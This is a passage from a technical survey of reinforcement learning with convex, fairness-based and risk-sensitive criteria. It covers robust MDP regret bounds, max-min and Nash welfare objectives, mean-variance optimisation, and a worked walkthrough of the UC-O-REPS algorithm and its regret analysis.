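The learner may never experience the transitions that determine its score. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make learning impossible. Suppose the set includes transitions to a closed bridge, which the van never encounters in training. The learner cannot find out which detour is best, yet the detour affects its score in every episode. If the set allows a fraction ρ of the probability to move to other next states, every learner has regret of at least order ρLT in some robust MDP. Lu and colleagues obtain regret of order √T by assuming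 that some state has the highest possible loss whatever the learner does. The worst transitions then move probability to that state, where the learner has nothing to learn.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, consider states that are rare in training rather than absent. Let C be the largest factor by which a policy's worst-case transitions raise its probability of visiting any state, and let S be the number of states at each step. Their algorithm, for the same type of uncertainty set, has total regret of order √(C L⁴ S³ |A| T) when T is large, omitting logarithmic factors. They also prove that every learner has regret of at least order √(CT) on some robust MDPs.

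C can be very large. Suppose that at each of 20 junctions in training, a fair coin flip determines whether the van continues or goes home. If it passes all 20, it reaches a river and must choose between two crossings, both worse than going home. If the worst-case transitions always send the van on, C is 2²⁰. The learner sees the river in only about one in a million training episodes, but its score depends entirely on which crossing it would choose there.

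Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, state a regret bound of order √(L⁴(1 + σ)S|A|T), which does not depend on C, for uncertainty sets of radius σ in chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A long enough row of junctions contradicts this bound. A chi-squared set of radius 1 around a fair coin is just large enough to include a coin that always sends the van on. Each extra junction therefore doubles C and multiplies the unavoidable regret for large T by √2, so this regret grows exponentially with L, while the stated bound grows only as a power of L.

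### Learning fair policies

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove regret bounds for the max-min goal itself. Each of n people has a reward function that stays the same in every episode. The learner knows these functions but not the transitions. In each episode, their algorithm plays the policy with the best max-min score under the most favourable transition model that fits the data so far. Its total regret is of order L²S√(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors. This matches Rosenberg and Mansour's bound for total expected loss under changing losses, since |X| is about LS.

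The bound does not grow with n. The same limit applies to how much an error in the transition model can change each person's expected total, and the smallest total cannot change by more than the largest of these changes. Mandal and Gan also use the weight-player game to improve the bound by a factor of L, but only for the weaker regret that compares totals over the whole run.

Park and colleagues give no regret bound, but they test their method with neural networks. In one task, the learner controls the traffic lights at a crossroads where more cars arrive from the north and south than from the east and west. The loss for each direction is proportional to its cars' waiting time. The worst direction's total loss was 1,455 with their method, against 2,397 for a standard learner trained on the average loss of the four directions. Their method put 73% of the weight on north and south. A third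 learner's worst total was 1,837, but it was trained on the realised form of the max-min goal, while the comparison used the expected form, which only Park and colleagues' method optimises directly.

Their other main test is less informative about fairness. In a maze, the learner can collect one object of the first type and three of the second. Their method collected 0.96 and 2.88 on average, while the learner trained on the average reward collected 0.76 and 2.56. Collecting everything is best for both goals, so a perfectly trained learner of either kind would do that. The difference therefore reflects how well each method trained, and the test doesn't show what happens when the goals conflict.

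Eaton and colleagues extend the game to very large numbers of groups. If people differ in d yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they have a low income, combining the attributes gives 2^d groups. Thirty attributes give about a billion groups, too many to keep a separate weight for each, so the weight player calls a routine that finds the worst-off group without listing them all. For a finite MDP of moderate size, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is polynomial in the number of states and the logarithm of the number of groups, so it grows slowly with the number of groups. For large state spaces, they prove a similar result when the groups have a suitable structure, as these combinations do.

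Their experiment is much smaller, with only three groups, so it cannot test how the method performs with billions. A learner moves around a network in which each node belongs to a group, and a group earns rewards when the learner visits its nodes. The policy with the highest total reward goes to a node in the group with the highest rewards and stays there. Eaton and colleagues instead required every group to average a reward of at least 0.04 per step, which is a constraint rather than a pure max-min goal. Fictitious play met it within a few rounds, but raising the minimum lowered the total reward. It also has a weaker guarantee than their other algorithms because it converges eventually but can take exponentially long in the worst case.

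### Objections to the maximum

One objection to the maximum is that, like a sum, it depends on how the designer scales the losses. If the first loss is fuel and the designer switches to a unit half the size, the fuel totals double to 1.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The best probability of playing A then falls from 5/11 to 2/9, even though the trips are the same.

Designers can respond by normalising each loss so that its lowest possible total becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A then has totals of (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), so the best mixture is half and half, whatever the units. But the result now depends on which other policies are available. Adding a policy with totals of (1.5, 0.6) on these scales, which is worse than A on both losses, stretches the first scale and raises the best probability of A to 3/5. The designer must also know or estimate the ranges.

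Another option is to choose the scale of each loss. Multiplying each loss by a factor that reflects its importance and taking the largest result gives a weighted maximum, or Tchebycheff scalarisation. Varying the factors gives different trade-offs between the losses. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) favours this approach over other ways of combining objectives and analyses a smoothed version of the maximum. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the weighted maximum with an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value, and bounds the number of samples the combined method needs.

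Another objection is that only the worst loss counts, so totals of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) get the same score although the second is plainly better. In Mandal and Gan's terms, the max-min goal violates Pareto optimality, the principle that a policy should score higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The min-max criterion does have one advantage over equalising the losses. If some policy gives every group the same loss c, the min-max policy's largest loss is at most c, so it leaves no group worse off.

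Generalised Gini welfare avoids these ties. It sorts the losses from largest to smallest and adds them with decreasing weights, so every loss counts but larger ones count more. For A and B, the min-max mixture remains best as long as the larger loss has a weight above 7/11. Below that, B is best, as with a plain sum. Mandal and Gan prove the same regret rate as for the max-min goal, but their planning step takes time that grows faster than exponentially with the number of people. Changing the units of one loss can still change which policy is best.

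Nash social welfare is the product of the people's expected total *rewards*. Changing the units of one person's rewards doesn't change how it ranks policies, because doubling those rewards doubles the product for every policy. Mandal and Gan show that, up to transformations that preserve the ranking, it is the only measure that meets their four axioms: Pareto optimality, equal treatment of people, continuity, and a condition that comparisons depend only on the ratios between each person's totals. Maximizing it protects the worst-off less than the max-min goal does. If each total reward is one minus the total loss, the best policy plays A with probability 1/7, and the losses are 0.2 and 0.543. In general, with n people, each person gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the max-min policy. Adding a constant to someone's rewards can change the ranking, so the choice of zero matters.

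The regret bound for Nash welfare is much larger, at order nL^(n+1)S√(|A|T), and Mandal and Gan prove that growth of order (L/2)^n is unavoidable. Much of this comes from the scale of Nash welfare, a product that can be as large as L^n. Divided by that maximum, their upper bound is of order nLS√(|A|T), which grows only linearly with the number of people, n.

A designer who prefers not to commit to a single score can look for a set of policies, as Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) do in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if, for every k, its k worst-off people together get at least as much reward, and for some k they get more. With k = 1 this compares the worst-off person's reward, and with k = n, the number of people, it compares the sums. In transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam,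 their method outperformed common multi-objective approaches, especially when there were many objectives. The designer still has to choose among the policies that no other policy dominates.

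## Trading expected loss against its spread

A designer with a single loss function may still prefer steady losses to erratic ones. The usual approach, which Harry Markowitz introduced for investment portfolios in 1952, is to weigh the expected result against its variance. Rosenberg and Mansour's loss-with-risk criterion has a similar purpose but measures a different kind of spread.

### A penalty for concentrated losses

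For expected step losses v_k, the criterion defined earlier is

α(Σ_k v_k)^c + (1 − α) Σ_k (v_k)^c.

Two policies with expected step losses of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both have an expected total of 1, so they tie on the first term. With c = 2, the sum of squares in the second term is 0.5 for the even policy and 1 for the other. The criterion therefore penalises loss concentrated in a few steps. A larger c penalises it more. With c = 3, the sums are 0.25 and 1.

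Within one episode, the first term ranks policies by their expected total loss. Over many episodes, it also penalises loss concentrated in a few of them. Suppose α = 1 and c = 2. One route has a total loss of 0 in odd episodes and 1 in even ones, while another always has 0.6. Their average squared losses are 0.5 and 0.36, so the second route is the comparator despite its higher average loss.

### Two readings

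Rosenberg and Mansour's definition applies the powers to expected losses. In a one-step episode with c = 2, a sure loss of 0.5 and a fair gamble between losses of 0 and 1 therefore both score 0.25, whatever α is. A risk-sensitive criterion would normally score them differently.

Lemma 3.2 leads to a different second term, because its proof raises each step's actual loss to the power c before taking the expectation. The gamble's expected squared loss is 0.5, so with α = 1/2 it scores 0.375, while the sure loss still scores 0.25. For c = 2, the score under the lemma's reading exceeds the score under the literal reading by (1 − α) times the sum of the variances of the step losses.

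Under the lemma reading, if every loss is either 0 or 1, raising it to a power doesn't change it, so the second term is 1 − α times the expected total. Within an episode, the criterion then ranks policies exactly as total expected loss does, regardless of spread.

Both readings are convex in the occupancy measure. The literal one is convex because each v_k is linear in that measure and raising a non-negative number to a power above 1 is convex. But neither reading is the variance of the episode total.

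### Why the occupancy measure does not determine variance

Suppose an episode has two steps with one state each, and in each state the learner can choose a loss of 0 or 1. It flips a fair coin to choose at the first step. At the second step it can flip again, repeat its first choice or do the opposite. All three policies choose each action with probability 1/2 at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure. The table compares them with the two sure sequences from before. The expected total loss is 1 in every row.

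| Losses at the two steps | Second term, literal | Second term, lemma | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two independent flips | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One flip, then the same loss | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One flip, then the opposite loss | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

(The second terms are for c = 2, before multiplying by 1 − α.)

The variance depends on how the losses at different steps are correlated, which the occupancy measure doesn't capture. Therefore, no function of the occupancy measure, convex or not, can equal the variance for all policies.

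Excluding policies with memory solves only part of the problem. A memoryless policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure, so its variance is a function of that measure, but the function is not convex. Variance is the expected square of the total loss minus the square of its expected value, and subtracting that square adds a concave term. In a one-step episode, for example, always choosing a loss of 0 and always choosing a loss of 1 both have zero variance, but an even mixture has variance 1/4. The usual regret bound in online convex optimisation replaces each episode's loss with a tangent and relies on the tangent never lying above the loss. Convexity guarantees this, but a tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the bound no longer follows.

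### Evaluating variance and minimising it

The variance of a given policy is easy to compute. According to Bisi (2022), in *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Matthew Sobel derived a recursion for it in 1982 for discounted rewards. For an episode of fixed length and a memoryless policy, the recursion is

W(x) = Var[ ℓ(x,a) + V(x′) ] + E[ W(x′) ],

where V(x) is the expected loss from state x to the end and W(x) is the variance of that loss. The first term comes from the next step taking the learner to better or worse states, and the second is the variance that remains afterwards.

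The recursion works for evaluating the variance but not for minimising it. Suppose a van reaches one of two places with equal probability. At the first, the remaining loss is always 0.8. At the second, the van can take either a sure loss of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of 0.7 and 0.9. The sure loss has the lower variance from there on, but it makes the total either 0.8 or 0, with variance 0.16. With the gamble, the variance of the total is only 0.005. In the additive case, improving what happens after any state can never make the total worse. Sobel called this property "consistent choice", and variance does not have it.

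*Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that Sobel's paper contained no optimisation algorithm. The general obstacle is that dynamic programming can optimise only generalised means exactly, as Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. A mean with a variance penalty is not a generalised mean.

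The sunk-loss argument fails too. Suppose the first road has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the van can then choose a second road with a loss of 0 or 1. The score to minimise is the expected total loss plus λ times its variance, with λ = 4. Always choosing a loss of 0 on the second road gives an expected total of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 1.5. Choosing a loss of 1 only when the first loss was 0 makes the total exactly 1 in every run, for a score of 1. The van therefore scores better by taking a loss it could have avoided.

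### How hard the optimisation is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy can meet both a target for the mean and a limit on the variance. Deciding only whether zero variance is possible is also NP-hard.

Like the hardness proof by Santos and colleagues, theirs uses the subset-sum problem, here with half the sum of the list as the target. In a version rescaled to avoid negative losses, the episode ends at once with probability 1/2, with a loss equal to the target. Otherwise the learner goes through the numbers one by one and either takes each as a loss or skips it. The variance is zero only if the numbers it takes always add up to the target. This is possible for 3, 5, 6 and 8, where the target is 11, since 3 + 8 = 11. The early ending is needed because without it every deterministic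 policy would have zero variance.

The problem remains NP-hard for memoryless policies, even if all the numbers involved are small. For policies that can randomise and use the total loss so far, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an approximation algorithm. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, the largest possible loss and the inverse of the permitted errors in the mean and variance.

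The algorithm works with the probability of each combination of state and running total. The mean and the expected square of the total are both linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the smallest expected square for each narrow range of means. A memoryless policy must also behave the same way in a state whatever the running total. This extra condition is not linear, which is why the larger class of policies is easier.

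The NP-hardness result rules out fast exact algorithms, but a learner never needs an exact optimum. If the algorithm's errors are at most ν in the mean and ε in the variance, the penalised score is off by at most ν + λε.

### Choosing a comparator

These results affect the choice of comparator. Rosenberg and Mansour use the best memoryless policy, which does as well as any policy with memory under their convex criteria. Under a variance penalty it can do much worse. With λ = 4, the best memoryless policy for the van with two roads scores 1.5 and the best policy with memory scores 1. As with the realised min-max criterion, a learner can therefore have zero regret against memoryless policies but a regret of 0.5 per episode against policies with memory. The best memoryless policy is also harder to compute in general than the best policy with memory.

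The choice between penalising variance and limiting it also matters. If the designer penalises variance, randomising cannot improve the score, because the variance of a mixture is never less than the average variance of its parts. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal in this case.

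When the variance is limited, randomising can reduce the expected loss. In an example adapted from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, one action has a sure loss of 1 and another has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the variance must not exceed 1/8, the only deterministic option is the sure loss. Choosing the second action with probability 0.29 also meets the limit and reduces the expected loss to about 0.85. No value of λ would select this mixture, so the two versions can have different comparators. If the designer forbids random choices, a policy with memory can partly replace them by basing its action on an irrelevant earlier chance event.

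A more modest comparator is the policy with the lowest variance among those with the lowest expected loss. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020) notes that finding this policy reduces to solving another standard MDP. In the recursion above, the values V(x′) are now fixed, so the first term is an ordinary loss for each state and action. However, this comparator excludes any policy with a higher expected loss, even one with less spread.

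### Sublinear regret against policies with memory

Sublinear regret is possible even against the best policy with memory, at least when losses come from a fixed distribution. The key is to write the variance as a minimum:

Var(Z) = min_b E[(Z − b)²],

where Z is the episode total and the best b is its mean. The penalised score is then the minimum over b of E[Z + λ(Z − b)²]. For any fixed b, this is the expected value of a function of the total, which standard methods can handle if the learner keeps track of the loss so far.

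*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to a family of criteria that includes mean-variance. Rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. In each episode, the algorithm picks the b that looks best under an optimistic estimate and plays the corresponding policy. Total regret over T episodes is of order V√(LS|A|T), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states at each step and V is the largest size of the transformed reward. For a variance penalty, V is 1 + λ. Regret grows with T at the same rate as standard regret, so the variance penalty only multiplies it by a factor that doesn't depend on T. The theorem doesn't cover losses that change arbitrarily between episodes.

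Xia and Yu search for b by alternating between finding the best policy for the current b and setting b to that policy's mean. They prove that this search stops after finitely many rounds, but it may stop at a local optimum. In the example of the van with two roads, if the search starts from b = 0.5, the best policy always takes the lower-loss road. Its mean is 0.5, so the search stops with a score of 1.5. If the search starts from b = 1, the best policy takes the higher-loss road after good luck. Its mean is 1, so the search stops at the better score of 1. A learner whose regret bound is relative to a local optimum could therefore still be 0.5 per episode worse than the best policy.

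In experiments, one method found the global optimum for investment and queueing problems but only local optima for inventory management. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a method that reaches the global optimum in finitely many iterations, but it is designed for undiscounted problems that run forever.

### Measuring variance step by step

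Some researchers measure the spread of individual step losses instead of the variance of the total. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989) penalises variability in the stream of rewards and formulates the problem in terms of state-action frequencies. Bisi defines "reward volatility" as the average squared distance between a step's reward and the average reward per step, a definition that also works for losses.

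Volatility is closely related to Rosenberg and Mansour's criterion. For an episode of L steps with expected total m and volatility ν², the expected sum of squared step losses is Lν² + m²/L. With c = 2, the lemma reading therefore ranks policies with equal expected totals by their volatility. Volatility is not convex, because it subtracts the square of the mean, but Rosenberg and Mansour's criterion is convex because it leaves out that subtraction.

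Low volatility guarantees low variance, but not the other way round. Bisi proves a bound for discounted rewards, and the corresponding bound on the variance of the total reward over an episode of L steps is L²ν². In the coin example, this bound is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The repeated flip has exactly this variance, while the opposite flip has the same volatility but zero variance.

Researchers disagree about whether volatility measures risk. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, object that it penalises changes that involve no uncertainty. In their maze example, one path to the goal always gives the same total reward, so its variance is zero. Raising the reward at the goal from 10 to 20 increases the volatility from 10 to about 36, and in their experiments this kind of penalty kept the learner from reaching the goal. Bisi would reply that interim results matter in some fields.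 A trader who holds a share that swings widely but ends where it started has no variance in the total, but may be ruined by the swings.

In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) give each step its own target. A bank selling a large holding expects bigger losses at the start, when it still has most of the holding, and they see no reason to penalise a pattern known in advance. They therefore measure each reward against the expected reward for that step. For episodes of fixed length, this gives the sum of the step variances. When c = 2, the two readings of Rosenberg and Mansour's criterion differ by 1 − α times this sum. Among policies with equal expected totals, the literal reading penalises only uneven timing, Cacciamani and colleagues' criterion penalises only randomness, and the lemma reading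 penalises both.

### Good surprises

The main objection to variance is that it penalizes an unexpectedly low loss as much as an unexpectedly high one. The van that wastes its good luck therefore gets a better score than one that always takes the lower-loss road, even though its policy never does better and does worse in half of all runs.

A common response is to count only deviations on the bad side of the mean. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this measure, the semivariance, as widely used in portfolio management because it fits investors' intuitive idea of risk. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Always taking the cheap road has a semivariance of 0.125, so the wasteful policy still wins if λ is above 4. This happens because good luck lowers the mean loss, so the ordinary outcome counts as a bad deviation.

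Cacciamani and colleagues use a more thorough repair, the smallest change to mean-variance that prevents a pure gain from making the score worse. They apply it to the reward of each step, but it also works for a total. The policy's score is the best it could get by discarding some of its gains, though they are discarded only when calculating the score. With λ = 4, the van that always takes the cheap road gets its best score, 0.9375, when its lucky total is counted as 0.75 instead of 0. This is lower, and so better, than the wasteful policy's score of 1. In effect, the penalty grows with the square of a small windfall, but beyond a threshold it grows only as fast as the windfall itself.

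Variance is sometimes the right measure. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of coating components with a material. The manufacturer wants a thick coating but also wants the components to be alike, so an unusually thick coating is a defect too. If the episode totals are symmetric around their mean, the semivariance is half the variance, so the two measures rank policies the same way once the weight is adjusted.

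Another objection to penalizing variance is that the preferred policy can depend on the units of loss. As Luo and colleagues point out, multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the mean by that constant but the variance by its square. With λ = 1.5, the van takes the lower-loss road, but if a change of units doubles every loss, it starts taking the higher-loss road when it has been lucky. Rosenberg and Mansour's criterion avoids this problem because both of its terms scale by the same factor. Luo and colleagues replace the variance with the Gini deviation, half the expected absolute difference between the totals of two independent runs, which scales like the mean.

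### Current work on mean-variance learning

Much recent work concerns estimation. The gradient of the variance contains the product of the mean and the mean's gradient, and an unbiased estimate of that product needs two independent sets of runs. The squared totals also make the estimates sensitive to scale. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes estimating the variance from a given state and action either by tracking the expected square and subtracting the square of the mean, or by learning the variance directly through a recursion.

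Regret bounds are rarer. In *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024) define regret as the shortfall in Sharpe ratio relative to the best strategy for an investor who knows the market perfectly and commits to a plan at the start. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's expected excess return divided by its standard deviation. Under Black-Scholes, a standard model of share prices, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They also compared their method with 13 alternatives on S&P 500 shares between 2000 and 2020, and it was consistently among the best.

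"Variance" refers to different quantities in this literature. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, uses the steady-state variance, which describes the spread of single rewards in the long run. A bound on one kind of variance doesn't necessarily hold for another.

Variance can also be used to improve training. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) trains learners on recorded data and reduces the influence of highly variable estimates. On two maze tasks, its smooth reweighting of the whole distribution of returns beat nine alternatives, including a mean-variance penalty. But the comparison measured how often the learner reached the goal, so it doesn't show which criterion a designer who cares about risk should choose.

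## Learning under convex criteria

Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) proved that when a criterion is convex in the occupancy measure, a learner can keep total regret to order √T over T episodes, even if the loss function changes arbitrarily between episodes and the transitions are unknown. In each episode, their algorithm replaces the criterion with a tangent, which turns the problem into an additive one that standard methods can handle.

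### Replacing the criterion with a tangent

Suppose the learner has chosen the occupancy measure q_t for episode t. A subgradient z_t of the criterion at q_t is a list of slopes, one for each combination of state, action and next state, whose tangent touches f at q_t and never lies above it. (At a kink there are several such tangents, and any of them will do.) For every occupancy measure q, therefore,

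f(q_t; ℓ_t) − f(q; ℓ_t) ≤ ⟨q_t − q, z_t⟩.

Summing the right-hand side over episodes gives the regret in an additive problem whose losses are the slopes z_t. Any bound on that regret also bounds the regret under the original criterion.

In the min-max example, policies A and B have expected totals of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6). If the learner plays A with probability 1/2, its expected totals are 0.45 and 0.4, so it scores 0.45, and the slopes are the values of the first loss function, 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The best mixture plays A with probability 5/11 and scores 0.418. The learner's regret against it is 0.032, and the tangent gives the same figure, (1/2 − 5/11) × (0.8 − 0.1). Against a comparator that always plays B and scores 0.6, the learner is 0.15 better, but 0.35 worse when measured on the tangent. Regret in the additive problem is always at least as large as the true regret.

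The slopes depend on the learner's own choice. If the learner plays A with a probability below 5/11, the second loss becomes the larger one and the slopes switch to 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. So the learner needs a method that can handle arbitrarily changing losses, even when its environment stays the same.

### UC-O-REPS step by step

Rosenberg and Mansour's algorithm is called UC-O-REPS, for "Upper Confidence Online Relative Entropy Policy Search". It extends Zimin and Neu's 2013 algorithm, which needs to know the transitions. Each episode goes as follows:

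1. The learner follows its policy π_t, records its path and then sees the whole loss function ℓ_t.
2. It estimates each transition probability by the fraction of past visits that led to each next state. It updates these estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.
3. It forms a confidence set of occupancy measures. A valid occupancy measure belongs to the set if the transitions it implies are close enough to the estimates.
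4. It computes a subgradient z_t of the criterion at q_t.
5. It multiplies each entry of q_t by exp(−η z_t), where η is a step size. Combinations with steep slopes lose weight.
6. The result is usually not a valid occupancy measure, so the learner projects it back, choosing the member of the confidence set that is closest in relative entropy. This is q_{t+1}.
7. It reads the next policy off q_{t+1}.

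Steps 5 and 6 together are called mirror descent. In the example with A and B, there are no transitions to learn, and the projection only rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. Starting from 1/2 with η = 0.2, the learner plays A with probabilities 0.500, 0.465, 0.430, 0.450 and 0.470, and scores 0.450, 0.426, 0.428, 0.420 and 0.429. Fictitious play averaged 0.691 on the same problem because it played only A or only B in each episode, whereas UC-O-REPS always plays a mixture.

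"Close enough" in step 3 means that, for each state x and action a, the absolute differences between the implied and estimated probabilities sum to at most

√( 2|X′| ln(T|X||A|/δ) / N(x,a) ),

where |X′| is the number of states at the next step, N(x,a) is the number of past visits and δ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. Suppose the van makes 10,000 trips, δ is 0.01 and a quarter of its highway trips so far have ended in a jam. After 100 highway trips, the set allows any jam probability up to about 0.65. After 2,500, it allows only 0.17 to 0.33.

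With probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains every occupancy measure possible under the true transitions, including the comparator's. But it also contains measures that are better than any policy can achieve. After 100 trips, for example, the learner may plan as if the highway never led to a jam.

### Two sources of regret

Let P_t be the transitions that q_t implies. Rosenberg and Mansour split the regret into two parts:

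- the transition part, which is how much worse the learner's policies score under the true transitions P than under P_t
- the loss part, which is how much worse the learner's measures q_t score than the comparator's

Suppose the van takes the highway and turns off if there is a jam, with the original losses. The true expected total is 0.375, but a q_t computed as if there were no jams gives 0.3, so the transition part for this episode is 0.075. The comparator follows the same policy, so the loss part is −0.075 and the regret is zero.

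The tangent inequality bounds both parts. For the transition part, Rosenberg and Mansour take the tangent at the occupancy measure that π_t really has. The difference in score is then at most F times the sum of the absolute differences between the real measure and q_t, where F is the largest size of any slope. This sum depends only on the errors in the estimated transitions, and the criterion plays no further role. The total is at most

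3FL|X| ( 2√(T ln(L/δ)) + 3√(T|A| ln(T|X||A|/δ)) ).

For the loss part, the usual analysis of mirror descent gives at most

ηF²LT + (L/η) ln(|X|²|A|/L²).

The first term comes from large steps, which overcorrect after each episode, and the second from small steps, which are slow to leave the starting point. The best η makes the two terms equal, and the loss part is then at most 2FL√(2T ln(|X||A|/L)). The designer has to know F and T in advance to set η this way.

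Theorem 5.1 combines the two. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, total regret over T episodes satisfies

R_T ≤ 15 F L|X| √( T|A| ln(T|X||A|/δ) ).

Nearly all of this comes from the transition part. With 10 steps, 1,000 states, 4 actions, a million episodes, F = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the loss part is about 69,000, or 0.07 per episode, while the bound on the transition part is about 1.1 billion. Total regret under the min-max criterion cannot exceed LT, which is 10 million here, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a problem of this size until about 33 billion episodes. For the van, with four states and two actions, the guarantee becomes useful after about 130,000 episodes. These are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

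Later work has tightened the transition part for summed losses. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reuses UC-O-REPS with confidence sets based on Bernstein's inequality, which are narrower for outcomes that are nearly certain. The larger improvement that Schlisselberg and colleagues proved in November 2026 does not directly apply to convex criteria. Their proof assumes the losses are fixed in advance, but slopes depend on the learner's earlier choices. It also requires the policy at each step to depend only on information about later steps, but under the min-max criterion, the slopes at every step depend on which loss function has the largest total over the whole episode, including earlier steps.

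### How large F is

For total expected loss, the slopes are the losses themselves. These lie between 0 and 1, so F = 1.

For the min-max criterion, the slopes are the values of whichever loss function has the largest expected total at q_t, so F is again 1. Taking the worst case over several loss functions therefore does not increase this bound, however many functions there are. The min-max problem is also at least as hard as the additive problem, because total expected loss is the special case with a single loss function.

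The criterion for loss with risk is steeper. In the version that follows from Lemma 3.2, the slopes are

αc⟨q, ℓ⟩^(c−1) ℓ + (1 − α)ℓ^c,

and since ⟨q, ℓ⟩ is at most L, F is at most αcL^(c−1) + 1 − α. With L = 10, c = 2 and α = 0.5, this is 10.5. (The literal reading of the criterion gives 11.) Average regret is proportional to F/√T, so guaranteeing the same average takes about 110 times as many episodes as for total expected loss.

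Much of this increase is due to scale, since with these values the criterion can reach 55, while total expected loss can reach only 10. When each bound is divided by the largest possible score under its own criterion, the result is about 1.9 times as large as for total expected loss. With c = 3, F rises to 150.5, but this ratio is only about 3.

Some convex criteria have no finite bound F on their slope. For example, a learner can explore its environment evenly by minimising Σ q ln q, the negative entropy of its visit frequencies q, but the slope of this function is infinite where q is zero. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* keeps the slope finite by replacing q with q + τ for a small positive τ. With τ = 0.001, the largest slope is about 5.9 in absolute value.

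The proof also has a small gap for criteria like this one. The bound on the loss part uses an inequality that holds only for non-negative slopes. Rosenberg and Mansour's three criteria have non-negative slopes, but exploration and imitation have slopes of both signs. Adding F to every slope repairs the proof, because it adds the same amount, FL, to every policy's loss. The change makes the constant in the bound larger.

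### Exploration bonuses and a cheaper update

The projection in step 6 takes a lot of computation. Rosenberg and Mansour reduce it to a convex minimisation whose only constraint is that some variables must be non-negative, but this problem has two variables for every combination of state, action and next state. With ten layers of 100 states and four actions, that is roughly 700,000 variables in every episode.

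*Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating the estimated transitions as correct and measuring the distance between successive policies by comparing only their action choices, instead of their whole occupancy measures. With these two changes, the next policy has a closed-form formula.

The learner may stop exploring. If the van hits jams on its first few highway trips, the learner will overestimate the probability of a jam. It may then avoid the highway and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. In the proof, this problem appears as an error in the comparator's estimated score. That error is weighted by how often the comparator visits each state, and the learner may rarely visit the states that the comparator visits often.

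Moreno and colleagues therefore subtract a bonus from the slopes, which makes rarely tried actions look better. For step n, it is

b(x,a) = F(L − n) √( 2S ln(S|A|LT/δ) / N(x,a) ),

where S is the number of states at each step, and N(x,a) counts as 1 if the learner has never tried the action. The bonus is large enough that the comparator's total bonus covers the error in its estimated score, so the two cancel in the proof. What remains is the sum of the bonuses along the learner's own paths. Each visit shrinks the next bonus, so this sum grows only like √T.

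The total regret is of order FL³S^(3/2)√(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors. Rosenberg and Mansour's bound is of order FL²S√(|A|T), since |X| is about LS. The bound for the method that needs less computation is larger by a factor of L√S, which is 100 for ten steps with 100 states each.

Moreno and colleagues tested the method on an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, with episodes of 40 steps and random disturbances that can push the learner into a neighbouring cell. In one task, the learner should spread its final position over three targets. The loss is the sum, over the targets, of the squared difference between 1 and the probability of ending there. Always ending at the same target gives a loss of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while ending at each a third of the time gives 3 × (2/3)² = 1.33. This is the expected form of the criterion, since any single run ends in only one place. The learner with bonuses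 reached the targets much faster than Greedy MD-CURL, a 2024 method without exploration. In the other task, which required reaching a target while avoiding certain cells, the learner with bonuses succeeded within 1,000 episodes, while Greedy MD-CURL never reached the target.

These experiments show that the bonuses help the learner explore. The criterion was the same in every episode, so the experiments don't test the learner against changing losses. They also don't include UC-O-REPS.

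### Which result came first

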